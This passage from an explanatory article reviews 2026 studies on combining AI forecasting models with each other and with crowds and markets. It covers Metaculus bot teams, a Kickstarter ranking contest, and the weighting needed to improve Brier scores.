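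Learning the weights mattered, perhaps partly because they did not have to add up to 1. If both models tend to overestimate the chance of yes, weights of 0.4 each correct for this by turning two forecasts of 0.5 into a combined forecast of 0.4. The strongest model got no such correction, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But Peng and colleagues tried recalibrating individual models and found that this could not generally explain the gains.

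The pairs did especially well on finance questions. The best model in each finance group scored between 0.21 and 0.25, so it was hardly better than always answering 50% and was easy to match. In politics the best models scored between 0.08 and 0.11, and pairs matched them less often.

Adding more models barely helped. With three models, at least one combination matched the best model in 12 groups, and with four or five models the number fell back to 11. Peng and colleagues also cite *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), in which Aitchison and colleagues found that the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a somewhat weaker model with different errors may be more useful to add.

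### Larger teams of bots

In Metaculus's contests, adding bots to a team improved its score at first and then lowered it. Metaculus calculated how teams of different sizes would have scored against the Pro forecasters in spring 2026, adding bots one by one, starting with those that did best on other questions. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with differences too small to rank them. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at about 50.

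Wilson reports that in the summer contest, the score fell from −0.26 for the top ten bots to −12.08 for all 274. A team with a score of −12.08 typically gives the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros do.

Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so the larger teams also had weaker members. The test therefore can't separate the effect of team size from that of the bots' skill, and it doesn't show that ten is the right size for a crowd of bots. Comparing random teams of different sizes, drawn from bots with similar records, would separate the two.

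Many of the bots were also closely related, since more than a third of the spring entrants were Metaculus's own simple bots, which share a standard prompt. A mistake caused by that prompt could appear in dozens of the forecasts that go into a median of all the bots. Some developers look for variety, such as the developer of nostreambot, which finished 11th in spring. It takes the median of several leading models and includes Grok because Grok's forecasts have a low correlation with the others'.

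### The venture tournament

Combining forecasts also helped little in a contest about start-up funding. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had models and people predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The fundraising was still under way, so nobody could know the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, and its 870 choices produced a ranking.

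The scores below are rank correlations with the money actually raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| These two models combined | 0.77 |
| Best of three investors | 0.45 |
| That investor combined with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 |
| Crowd of 346 managers | 0.19 |

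One pair of models did slightly better than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the difference was not significant. All the larger combinations did worse than Gemini alone, including the top three models, all 20 models, and all the models and people together. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that choosing the best model works better than simple averaging or voting.

That advice is hard to follow in advance, because they identified the best model from the results. With only 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so several other models could have been as good. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 new projects, the models' rankings in the two tests had a correlation of only 0.54. Using a small group of strong models would at least protect the user against picking the wrong one.

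The contest also differs from yes-or-no forecasting. Each comparison was a choice between two options, but the final score was for a ranking. None of the combinations used weights learned from earlier projects.

### How much weight does a weaker forecaster deserve?

A weaker model should get some weight if its Brier score is worse than the existing forecast's by less than *D*, the average squared gap between the two forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows that to meet this condition, the model must tend to be below the existing forecast when that forecast is too high and above it when it is too low, not just disagree with it by a lot.

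They also derive the best weight and the improvement it brings. If *G* is the amount by which the model's score is worse, their results can be written as

best weight = ½ × (1 − *G*/*D*), and improvement = (*D* − *G*)² / (4*D*) if *G* is below *D*.

For example, suppose a crowd scores 0.150 and *D* is 0.04:

| Model's Brier score | Best weight for the model | Score with the best weight | Score with equal weights |
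|---|---|---|---|
| 0.150 | 50% | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 0.160 | 38% | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| 0.170 | 25% | 0.148 | 0.150 |
| 0.190 | 0% | 0.150 | 0.160 |

A model that scores 0.170 can improve the crowd's forecast if it gets a quarter of the weight, but the gain disappears if the weights are equal. Equal weights help only if *G* is less than half of *D*. This could explain why adding weak bots to a team, or an investor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the result worse even if the weaker forecasters knew something useful.

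### Adding models to markets and crowds

The AIA Forecaster is an example of a weaker forecaster that deserves some weight, because combining it with market prices improved on the prices alone. According to Peng and colleagues, a supervising model reconciles several conflicting forecasts from the system for each event, and the system then calibrates the result statistically.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on a much wider range of forecasts, using 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. Each question already had a forecast: a market price, a crowd forecast or, for questions about data series, an average of standard statistical models. Four models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, forecast these questions without using search or seeing the existing forecast.

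For each question, they learned the weights only from questions that had already resolved. Each source of questions had its own weights, but when a source had little history, the method pulled its weights towards those for all sources together. With 50 resolved questions, the source's own weights and the shared weights counted equally. They then recalibrated the result and compared it with a recalibrated version of an existing forecast, so that fixing the market's or crowd's calibration would not count as a gain from the models.

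The best single model scored 0.0946, 25% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. The combination scored 0.0732, 3.35% better than the existing forecasts (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Using the same weights for every source gave 0.0743, so more than half of the gain did not depend on tailoring the weights. More complicated methods did not significantly outperform the tailored weights.

The gain varied greatly by source:

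| Source | Questions | Existing forecast | With models added | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | No |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | Yes |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | Yes |
| INFER, a forecasting site | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | Yes |
| FRED, economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | Yes |
| ACLED, conflict data | 72 | 0.1549 | 0.1491 | No |
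| Wikipedia data | 61 | 0.1409 | 0.1365 | No |
| Weather data | 78 | 0.1501 | 0.1500 | No |
| Yahoo Finance | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | No |

The models improved the forecasts from Manifold and the two crowds, but added almost nothing to those from Polymarket, where people trade real money. They also improved the statistical forecasts of economic data. The gains on the conflict and Wikipedia questions were about as large as some of the statistically significant ones, but there were too few of these questions to rule out chance.

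Within the markets and crowds, the models received the most weight where few people had taken part. Tiwari and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by number of participants or trading volume, relative to others from the same source. The models' combined weight averaged 20% in the group with the least participation and fell to 15%, 8% and 3% as participation rose. This pattern would make sense if larger crowds already have most of the information in the models' forecasts, although questions with more participation may also differ in other ways.

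The models' stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting when they would beat the existing forecast, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.50. A measure based on past comparisons between the model and the existing forecast had an AUC of 0.68.

### Asking the model before it sees the price

Tiwari and colleagues also tested showing the models the existing forecast before asking for their own. The models' average Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the gain from combining the two forecasts fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The correlation between the models' forecasts and the existing ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84, which suggests that the models partly copied what they saw. A user who plans to combine a model's forecast with a market price would therefore do better to get the forecast before showing the model the price, even though that forecast will score worse on its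 own.

The main result still needs confirmation on new events. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the combination improved the Brier score by 0.0023, about the same as before, but the 95% interval included zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049). The forecasts were also backtests, so leakage is possible, though less likely because all the questions had forecast dates at least 31 days after the models' stated cutoffs.

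Less encouragingly, Vaticinus Research found that models add almost no information to market prices. But it measured what a typical single model added, while Tiwari and colleagues combined four models and included many questions from outside markets. Both studies found little benefit where the existing forecast was a strong market price.

The four models in the hybrid test are old and had no access to news. A better system might add more, though greater accuracy does not guarantee it. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jeddi and colleagues, which found that more accurate models' forecasts are also more correlated with those of human crowds. Suppose a model trails the crowd by 0.02 and *D* is 0.04. The best combination then improves the crowd's score by 0.0025. If a newer model trails by only 0.005 but *D* has fallen to 0.01, the best combination improves the score by 0.0006.
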